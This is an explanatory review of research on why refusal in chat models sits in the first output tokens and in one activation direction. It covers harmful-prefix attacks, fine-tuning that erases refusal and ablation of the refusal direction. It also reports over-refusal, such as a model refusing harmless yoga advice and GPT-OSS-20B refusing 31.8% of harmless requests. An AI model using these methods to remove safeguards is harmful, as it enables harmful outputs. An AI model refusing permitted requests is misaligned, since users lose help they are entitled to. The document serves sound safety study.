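# Refusal in the first output tokens and in a single activation direction: what it implies about how fast fine-tuning erases refusal

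## How a chat model learns to refuse, and what one training step changes

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama-2-Chat to refuse some requests. When a user asks for help with a burglary or a bomb, the model usually replies with a short apology and a statement that it cannot help. Further training can remove this behaviour, sometimes unintentionally.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training changes a model's output mainly in the first few tokens of the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing one direction from a model's internal activations largely stops it refusing. If refusal depends on a few tokens and one direction, how many training updates should it take to erase, and does that number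 match real training runs?

### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the probability of the first token given the request, times the probability of the second given the request and the first token, and so on.

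The model does not go back and revise tokens it has generated, and each token becomes part of the input for every later one. The first few tokens can therefore have a disproportionate effect on the rest of the reply. A reply that opens with "I cannot" will most likely continue as a refusal, because refusals usually follow those words in human writing, while a reply that opens with "Sure, here is" will most likely continue with whatever the user asked for.

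The model first computes a logit, which can be any real number, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Suppose for simplicity that only two openings are possible, a refusal and an answer. If the model refuses with probability 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) is 2.94. With two options, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits. The *refusal margin* is the log-odds of starting a refusal rather than an answer at the first output position. A positive margin means that refusal is the more likely opening, and a margin of zero means that the two are equally likely.

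### Base models, aligned models and the training between them

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on a large body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse. An aligned model is the same model after training to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat are one such pair. Much of the evidence on refusal comes from comparing a base model with its aligned version.

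The usual measure for the comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which states how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each token, take its probability under the first distribution, multiply by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and add up the results. Say the aligned model gives a refusal opening 0.95 and an answer 0.05, while the base model gives 0.20 and 0.80. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is

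0.95 × ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80) = 1.48 − 0.14 = 1.34.

Further into the reply, the aligned model might split two candidate tokens 0.60 to 0.40 and the base model 0.55 to 0.45. The divergence there would be about 0.005, more than 200 times smaller than at the opening. The value also depends on the order of the distributions. Putting the base model first changes the divergence at the opening from 1.34 to 1.91. KL divergence is therefore only loosely a distance, and comparing figures requires checking which distribution comes first.

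Training uses a score for how badly the model predicted a token. The standard score is cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token in the training example. If the example opens with an answer and the model gave the answer's first token a probability of 0.05, the loss at that position is 3.00. If the model had given it 0.80, the loss would be 0.22. The loss for a whole reply is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

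Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowers this loss on example replies that the developers supply, which makes those replies more probable. To teach refusal, developers add pairs of harmful requests and written refusals. Citing earlier experiments, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that making these pairs about 5% of the training mix is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model family, lists roughly 110,000 prompts from safety datasets among the 2.15 million in the chat version's SFT mix, which is also about 5%.

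*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with SFT. The SFT model writes pairs of replies, people mark the one they prefer in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the language model writes new replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the SFT model keeps the language model from drifting too far. If the people comparing replies prefer refusals to harmful answers, refusals score well and become more common.

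Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the reward model and the sampling. It takes a request with a preferred and a rejected reply, here a refusal and a harmful answer. For each reply, it computes the log of the ratio between the probability the current model assigns to it and the probability a frozen reference copy assigns. The loss falls as this log ratio grows for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Each update raises the probability of the refusal, lowers that of the harmful answer, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

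The choice among these methods may affect how widely the findings below apply. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse by SFT, by SFT on written-out reasoning, and by a form of preference optimization, and found that the method changes how the model computes refusal internally. Plain refusal is also no longer the only training target. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but used "safe-completion" training for GPT-5 Thinking. The 2024 findings come from models trained the older way, to refuse.

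### The residual stream and directions in it

The second finding concerns the model's internals. A transformer, the kind of network behind all these models, keeps a list of numbers for every token position, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. This list is the *residual stream*. It starts as a code for the token itself. Each layer then reads it and adds two contributions: one from attention, which brings in information from the same and earlier positions, and one from a small network that works on each position separately. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, slightly simplified, one layer does this to the vector x:

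x → x + attention(x and all earlier positions) → that result + MLP(that result).

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the current position into logits, and softmax turns those into probabilities for the next token. Anything that affects the choice of the first output token must do so through this vector.

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a *direction* is an arrow of length one in that space. Projecting a vector onto a direction measures how much of the vector lies along it. In a two-dimensional example, the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is x = (2, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so x has a component of 2 along r. That part of x is 2 × r = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from x sets the component along r to zero without changing the rest of the vector, leaving (0.8, −0.6).

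Applying this subtraction to every activation at every layer and position is called *directional ablation*. The *refusal direction* is the direction in which average activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers choose it from many candidates based on its effect on refusal.

### Examples, epochs and steps

Fine-tuning updates the model's weights in a series of *gradient steps*. In each step, the computer calculates the loss on a batch of training examples and then the gradient, which describes how the loss changes as each weight changes. It then adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*.

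The number of steps is the number of examples divided by the batch size, times the number of epochs. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs with a batch size of 64. One epoch is 100/64, or about 1.6 steps. In practice, a program runs two steps if it uses the 36 leftover examples as a second batch, or one if it discards them. The full run of 25 epochs comes to about 39 steps by the same division.

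For comparison, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the official post-training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and listed the training settings in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*.

| Run | Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT (Banaei and colleagues) | 861,812 | 128 | 2 | 13,466 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO (Banaei and colleagues) | 371,767 pairs | 128 | 1 | 2,905 |
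| Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful pairs (Qi and colleagues) | 100 | 64 | 25 | about 39 |

"A hundred examples erase refusal" and "a handful of steps erase refusal" are different claims, because a run can repeat ten examples for a thousand steps or take a single step on ten thousand examples. The first claim is about how much data someone has to collect, and the second is about how far the weights have to move. Even step counts are comparable only when the step sizes are similar. In the OLMo 2 runs, the peak learning rate was twelve times higher for SFT (3 × 10⁻⁵) than for DPO (2.5 × 10⁻⁶).

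Suppose the two-opening model, with its refusal margin of 2.94, is trained on an example that opens with an answer. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin equals the current probability of refusing, 0.95. If the step acted on the margin itself with a learning rate of 1, the margin would drop by 0.95 to 1.99, and the probability of refusing would fall from 0.95 to 0.88. If the model already gave the answer a probability of 0.80, the margin would drop by only 0.20. Cross-entropy training pushes hardest where the model's prediction was worst, and for an aligned model trained on a harmful reply, the opening is one such place.

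Real training moves the margin indirectly, by changing billions of weights that all positions and all requests share. How far the margin moves per step depends on how sensitive it is to those weights and on the optimizer. These runs used AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient by the recent size of that gradient, so doubling the gradient does not generally double the step. The toy calculation therefore gives the direction and rough shape of the change, but not the number of steps.

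### Refusal rate and attack success rate

To count how many steps fine-tuning takes to erase refusal, we also need a way to tell when refusal is gone. The two common measures are the *refusal rate*, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines, and the *attack success rate* (ASR), which is the share that get a harmful answer. They need not add up to 100%, because a reply can also be gibberish, off topic or harmless advice. Fine-tuning that damages a model could therefore push the refusal rate to zero with little rise in ASR.

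Arditi and colleagues measure refusal and safety separately. Their refusal score checks a reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a separate classifier checks whether the content is unsafe. Qi and colleagues report ASR on 330 harmful requests, counting only replies that a GPT-4 judge rates 5 on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5. Other papers count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, which makes their ASR equal to one minus the refusal rate. An automated judge can produce the same result unintentionally. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that a jailbreak judge's output on harmful prompts equaled one minus the refusal rate to within 0.01, and that the judge also flagged 61–70% of replies to harmless prompts.

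The choice of judge can change the measured ASR severalfold. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical model replies to eight evaluators drawn from published work. On 520 Llama-3 replies to one automated attack, ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 5.0% by a human annotator's labels. Some of the gap came from differing definitions, such as whether a joke headline counts as fake news. Some came from errors, as when one moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. It follows from the analysis of judge error in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that such false positives distort ASR most when the true rate is low. If 1% of replies are truly harmful and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will report nearly 6%. A rise from 2% to 6% between two papers may therefore be due entirely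 to the judging, but a rise from 2% to 88% within one paper, under one judge, is hard to explain that way.

A low ASR also doesn't show whether a model refuses too much. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of matched harmless ones.

The way the program picks tokens also affects how many steps it seems to take to erase refusal. Arditi and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Over four steps, the toy model's probability of refusing falls from 0.95 to 0.88, 0.75, 0.59 and 0.44, so under greedy decoding it refuses every time until the fourth step and never after it. Qi and colleagues instead sample from only the most probable tokens that together make up 60% of the probability, so an opening well above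 that share is still chosen every time. On real test sets the refusal rate falls more gradually, because margins differ between requests. Even so, the rate can stay nearly flat while the margin shrinks, so refusal may seem to collapse well after it began to weaken.

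## Measured differences between aligned and base models at each output position

If safety training changes only the opening of a reply, later training may need to change only the opening to undo it. Most of the evidence for that premise comes from giving a base model and its aligned version the same text and recording where their predictions differ.

### Stock openings

Qi and colleagues first looked at how aligned models begin their refusals, using HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and Google's Gemma-7B-IT opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. The full refusals can be much longer than these two- or three-word openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply to a request for burglary instructions ran to 325 tokens.

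Qi and colleagues placed a refusal opening at the start of a base model's reply and let the model continue, to test how much depends on those first words. The table shows the share of these replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
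| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any supplied opening, the aligned versions gave harmful replies to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the same requests. With the longest opening, the base models came very close to these rates, although nobody had trained them to refuse. More explicit openings also reduced harmful replies further. An answer can still follow an apology, but one is unlikely to follow "but I cannot".

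A base model has evidently learned from human writing how to finish a refusal that someone else has started. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by teaching the model only to produce the opening. The experiment shows that this shortcut exists, but not that the developers' training relied on it. Some of the harmless replies may also not have been refusals, since 31.4% of the Llama base model's replies were harmless even with no supplied opening.

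In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a variant of this test on newer models. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write an assessment and a decision before each reply, then overwrote the decision with "refuse". Every reply was safe on 104 requests, each the last turn of a conversation built to elicit harmful content. But both models had already been through chat training, so this result is weaker evidence about what pretraining alone provides.

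### Divergence along a harmful answer

To test whether aligned models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between aligned and base models at each output position. They needed a fixed text because, if each model generated its own reply, the aligned model would refuse and the base model would answer, so after a few tokens the two would be continuing different replies.

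They therefore paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. For an instruction x and an answer y, they gave both models x and the first k − 1 tokens of y, and compared the two predictions for token k:

D(k) = KL( aligned(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ).

They then averaged D(k) over the dataset. At k = 1 neither model has been given any of the answer, so D(1) measures how differently the two would begin. At k = 20 both have been given the first 19 tokens of a harmful answer, so D(20) is large only if the aligned model would continue it differently from the base model, for instance by breaking off to refuse.

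For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training mostly changes the model's predictions for these first tokens, which they call *shallow safety alignment*.

The word "budget" needs some care. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole replies does equal a sum over positions:

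KL(whole replies) = Σₖ E[ D(k) ], with y₁…yₖ₋₁ drawn from the aligned model.

But the average in this formula is over replies that the aligned model itself would write, and on harmful requests those are nearly all refusals. The aligned model almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so that part contributes almost nothing to the true total, however large or small D(k) is there. The measured curve instead shows how much of the safety training would still be visible in the next token if a harmful answer had already begun.

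The profile therefore depends on which answers the researchers score, and Qi and colleagues scored only harmful text. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied a different kind of training. It compared Qwen-0.5B-Instruct before and after training on a larger model's reasoning traces, and found that the average divergence between the two versions was lower on unsafe responses than on safe ones.

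In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. Lin and colleagues then compared base and aligned models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. The two mostly agreed on the next token, and their disagreements were largely on stylistic words and became rarer later in the reply. Qi and colleagues later applied this kind of analysis to harmful requests and used it to explain why safety training is easy to get around.

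### After a harmful beginning

Even a small KL divergence between two models' predictions could matter if it occurred at an important token, so Qi and colleagues also tested behaviour. They gave the aligned models the first k tokens of a harmful answer and let them write the rest. As k grew, the share of harmful results rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. This agrees with the divergence profile, since both the predictions and the replies of the aligned models resemble those of the base models after the opening tokens.

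Later models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal from about 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Refusal fell more slowly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. These figures may somewhat understate how often models recover, because Zhang and colleagues looked only for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. They would have counted a model as complying if it refused later or in different wording.

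Zhang and colleagues found that aligned models still have safety knowledge in the middle of a harmful answer. In chat models, each assistant turn starts with special marker tokens. When the researchers inserted these markers again partway through a harmful answer, the models often stopped and refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. In the open models, a simple linear classifier applied to the hidden state at the inserted marker distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. Classification was much less accurate with the hidden state at the latest ordinary token of the answer.

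The model therefore contained the information while it continued writing the harmful answer. KL divergence cannot detect this information because it compares only next-token predictions. A small value late in a harmful answer means that safety training has little effect on what the model writes there, but the model may still contain information that the answer is harmful.

These results are consistent with shallow alignment, because inserting the marker starts a new reply, and refusal training has its strongest effect at the start of a reply. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show that safety training supplied the knowledge, since a base model might separate harmful from harmless text just as well.

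### Newer chat models

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the divergence measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, again with HEx-PHI. As with Llama-2, the divergence was higher at the early positions (about 1.8) than at the late ones (about 0.5), but 0.5 is still well above zero. If a base model gives two candidate tokens equal probability and the aligned model splits them 0.95 to 0.05, the divergence is about 0.5. The aligned model's later predictions therefore also differed from the base model's, though less than its early ones did.

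It is less clear how much of either figure has to do with safety. A base model and its chat version differ in much more than refusal, because chat training also teaches a tone, a layout and the habit of answering questions. Bach and colleagues counted the tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does, on harmful and on harmless requests:

| Requests | Positions 0–2 | Positions 15 and later |
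|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 35 |
| Harmless | 30 | 25 |

The count falls by 22% on harmful requests and by 17% on harmless ones, so much of the decline along the reply occurs even when there is nothing to refuse. Most of the tokens involved were punctuation, formatting and common words. For this count, Bach and colleagues paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the difference in release.

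*EOPSA* (2026), a paper on a safety training method, roughly estimates how much of such a divergence concerns safety. It classified the tokens on which a model and its safer teacher differed most. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of these and accounted for 48.3% of the divergence. The rest of the divergence was mostly style. The split will vary between model pairs, but it is a reason not to treat a KL profile as a pure measure of safety training.

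Another reason to expect differences at the start is that the base model is least sure there what comes next, so any training that changes how a model talks has the most room to make a difference. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that base models gave to each successive token of these responses. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this probability rose sharply after the first positions and then stayed high, at around 0.5, for both refusals and harmful answers. Lyu and colleagues also argue that this predictability is why safety training does not change how the model predicts later tokens.

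*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself that was instructed to behave safely. The weights were identical, so differences in chat format or general training could not contribute. On 500 harmful requests, scored along the model's own replies, the divergence between the two spiked within the first 10 tokens and faded after position 30. Openers such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly" and layout markers such as "Title" accounted for much of it. This result comes from a very small model and shows where a safety instruction acts, not where safety training has acted. But it suggests that the early peak between base and chat models is not merely a side effect of learning to chat.

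In these studies, newer chat models also differ most from their base models at the early output positions. The Llama 3.1 figures fit less well with the stronger claim that alignment hardly changes the later positions.

### Reasoning models

An ordinary chat model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat begins its reply with the first output token. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 first write a chain of thought, often hundreds of tokens long, so their opening words reveal little about whether they will refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled replies from two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, one built on Llama (8B) and one on Qwen (7B). The great majority of replies began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. Counting stock refusal phrases at the first position would therefore find almost no refusals.

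The opening still strongly affects whether the response is harmful. When Yang and colleagues made the chain of thought begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", the share of harmful responses on the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B model. This resembles the base-model experiment of Qi and colleagues, except that longer openings were not reliably better. With openings of two to eight tokens, the harmful share ranged from 3.5% to 10.5% for the 8B model and from 15.7% to 27.8% for the 7B model.

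Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied how early the outcome is settled when nobody interferes. For each of Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the hidden state at the first thinking token whether the model would eventually refuse. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, was between 0.84 and 0.95 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A classifier that saw only the token itself did little better than guessing, so the information that predicts refusal at the first position is in the activations rather than the visible word.

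Ri and colleagues also cut chains of thought short at various points and sampled eight final replies from each shortened chain. They scored disagreement among the eight as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that were refusals. The score is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first 20% of the thinking, the average score was already below 0.2. Turning thinking off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

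In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated several chains of thought for each request and found that the choice of chain often determined whether the model refused. They then examined the 32 prompts per model for which this effect was strongest. In the Llama model trained on R1's reasoning, the outcome was mostly fixed within the first few sentences, and often after one. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually over the whole chain.

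The two studies can be reconciled because they used different kinds of prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts that a model might either refuse or answer, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them presumably clear cases. For most requests, the outcome is better described as set early. For borderline ones, the reasoning can determine the outcome, and in GPT-OSS-20B it may do so late.

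Poorly aligned reasoning models may also have a second critical position at the end of their thinking, where the reply begins. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate from the hidden state at any token how likely the model was to refuse. In these models, the estimate rose and stayed high through most of the thinking, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the reply. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

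Yang and colleagues, by contrast, compared R1-trained models with ordinary chat models from the same families and found that a refusal signal in the reasoning models' activations fell away at the first generated token. Both teams studied the same 7B and 8B models, but Yin and colleagues read the activations with a classifier on the last layer, while Yang and colleagues used an average over all layers of directions taken from the chat models. Until someone applies both methods to the same responses, it is hard to say whether the teams found two separate drops or measured the same drop differently.

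None of these four studies measures KL divergence between a model before and after safety training. Two others do, and both found divergence less concentrated at the opening. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to make reasoning models assess the safety of a request within the chain of thought. Divergence from the same reasoning model before this training was high throughout the response on harmful requests and low throughout on general tasks. The training therefore changed later positions selectively, but it is less certain what it changed there. Sun and colleagues first taught the model a fixed pattern of assessing the request, identifying the intent, justifying the verdict, refusing and redirecting. A new format this long would raise the divergence at many positions, whether or not each of them matters for safety.

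Ma and colleagues report a different profile. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for the decision they write before the reply. The divergence between trained and untrained versions was spread over the positions of the assessment, peaked near those of the decision, and then faded. They conclude that training moved the critical point from the first token to the decision, but their measurement supports this only loosely. They scored all models on replies that the original model wrote without the special prompt, so the scored text may not contain an assessment or a decision at all. They took the decision's position from other responses, written by the trained models. The peak therefore shows that training changed predictions at roughly that distance into a response, but not that it changed them at the decision itself.

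Their behavioural test is more direct. They forced each model to decide to refuse, then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply, much as Qi and colleagues had done. In the untrained versions, a few tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model resisted short harmful openings well, and its resistance fell gradually as the openings grew longer. The trained Qwen3 model was only slightly more resistant than its untrained version. This kind of training can make refusal extend further into a response, but how much further varies between models. Qi and colleagues achieved a similar effect by adding training data.

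Diffusion language models start with a blank response and fill in its positions over a series of steps, in no fixed order. The notion of depth does not fit them because it assumes that a model writes from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) checked whether a refusal word was ever the top candidate at any of the first 16 positions while one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, filled in its responses. This happened in 100% of the responses that ended up safe and 98% of those that ended up unsafe. In the safe responses, the refusal words stayed likely for longer before the model committed to a token. Whether such a model refuses depends more on whether a refusal word stays likely until the model commits than on the word's position.

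## Experiments that remove or add a single refusal direction

Comparing output distributions shows where in a reply safety training has changed a model's predictions, but not what inside the model causes the change. Arditi and colleagues looked for the cause in the residual stream by altering activations along one direction and checking whether the model still refused. They tested 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The developers of Qwen and Yi had aligned their models by fine-tuning on example replies, while Google and Meta had used preference optimization for Gemma and Llama, so the result is not specific to either method.

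### Finding the direction

The search used a method known as *difference-in-means*. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at every layer, at the tokens that the chat template places between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. At these positions the model has read the whole request but has not yet written anything. For each layer and position, they computed

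v = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions).

Averaging removes most differences between individual instructions, such as topic, and keeps the difference between the two groups. Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector r.

Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged (4, 3) on harmful instructions and (1, −1) on harmless ones. The difference v is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). The average component along r is 4.8 for harmful instructions and −0.2 for harmless ones.

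Each combination of layer and position yields its own vector, which makes 160 candidates for Llama-3 8B. Arditi and colleagues chose among them using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Instead of generating full replies, they estimated the refusal margin from the total probability of the tokens with which each model usually begins a refusal. They picked the candidate whose removal lowered the average margin on harmful instructions the most, subject to three conditions:

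- Adding the vector had to make the average margin on harmless instructions positive.
- Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.1.
- It could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only encode a particular output word, such as "I".

The researchers chose each direction for its effect on these 64 instructions, so its success on them proves little. The stronger evidence comes from results on new requests and from finding a suitable candidate in all 13 models. The candidate for Llama-3 70B passed narrowly. Adding it raised the average margin on harmless instructions to only 0.13, which is close to even odds, compared with 7.68 in Llama-3 8B.

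### Removing it and adding it

Directional ablation replaces an activation x with

x′ = x − r(r·x).

In the two-entry example, a harmful request might produce x = (5, 2.5). Its component along r is 5, and removing that component leaves x′ = (2, −1.5). Arditi and colleagues removed the component at every layer and position, because a later layer could otherwise add it back. A fixed edit to the model's weights has exactly the same effect and needs no training.

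*Activation addition* instead adds the whole vector v at all positions, but only at the layer it came from. A harmless request with x = (2, −1) has a component of 0.4 along r. Adding v gives (5, 3) and raises that component to 5.4, which is in the range of a harmful request.

Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal. If a model could refuse without it, refusals would continue after the ablation. But ablation cannot show that the direction triggers refusal. Addition tests whether the direction is sufficient, by supplying it when nothing in the request calls for a refusal.

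To test whether the direction is necessary for refusal, Arditi and colleagues used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe replies. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that a classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. More replies were safe than were refusals because a reply can be harmless without refusing the request. For instance, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama-3 70B explained why it is round.

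Adding the refusal vector to the models' activations on 100 harmless requests made the models refuse those requests, so the vector was sufficient to cause refusal. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

When Arditi and colleagues asked an ablated Llama-3 8B to write out its own standard refusal sentence, it did. The ablation therefore changed when the model refuses without removing its ability to produce the usual words of refusal.

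Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B for four epochs on 243 harmful question-and-answer pairs reduced its refusal rate to 0% and its share of safe replies to 8%, close to the results of ablating the refusal direction. The similar results don't show that fine-tuning works by removing the same direction.

### Side effects

Removing the direction hardly changed the models' general abilities. On five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the average drop was below one percentage point. Llama-3 70B, for example, went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen 7B had the largest drop, from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K.

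The two-entry example suggests why ablation does little damage. Harmless activations have an average component of −0.2 along r, so setting it to zero barely changes them. Subtracting the whole vector v would also bring harmful activations down to the harmless range, but it would push the average component of harmless ones to −5.2, far from any value the model normally produces. In Llama-3 8B, both methods cut the refusal rate to 1%, but ablation raised the average loss per token on the model's own replies to harmless instructions from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441.

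The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, where rejecting a question's premise resembles refusing. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the ablated version gave reasons why governments might hide the truth.

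Part of this drop seems to come from the choice of vector rather than the loss of refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. On Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, compared with 56.7 for the optimized direction. Over seven models, using the optimized directions reduced the drop by 40% on average and stopped refusals about as effectively. The difference-in-means direction evidently includes some features that are not needed for refusal.

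### Where removal was not enough

Ablation was much less effective in some models when the conversation began with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer. Llama-2's default system prompt contains lengthy instructions to be safe and avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench.

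| Model | ASR with default system prompt | ASR without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The wording of the prompt does not fully explain the difference. When Arditi and colleagues gave the Llama-2 prompt to Qwen 7B and 14B, ASR fell by only about 4 and 6 points, respectively. When they tried 12 different system prompts, ASR averaged 30.0% for Llama-2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points).

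Llama-2 can therefore still avoid giving a harmful answer without this direction if its system prompt asks for safety, though ASR doesn't distinguish refusals from other harmless answers. The direction is necessary for Llama-2's safe behaviour only under some conditions. The main experiment gave Llama-2 no system prompt, and removing the direction works better in that condition.

### Three claims behind the word "single"

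The statement that a single direction mediates refusal can mean at least three things:

1. Removing one direction is enough to disable refusal.
2. The model represents refusal in one direction only.
3. The meaning of that direction is "refuse".

The experiments of Arditi and colleagues support claim 1 for ordinary harmful requests to the 13 models, except Llama-2 under a safety prompt. The researchers call their work an existence proof and caution that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

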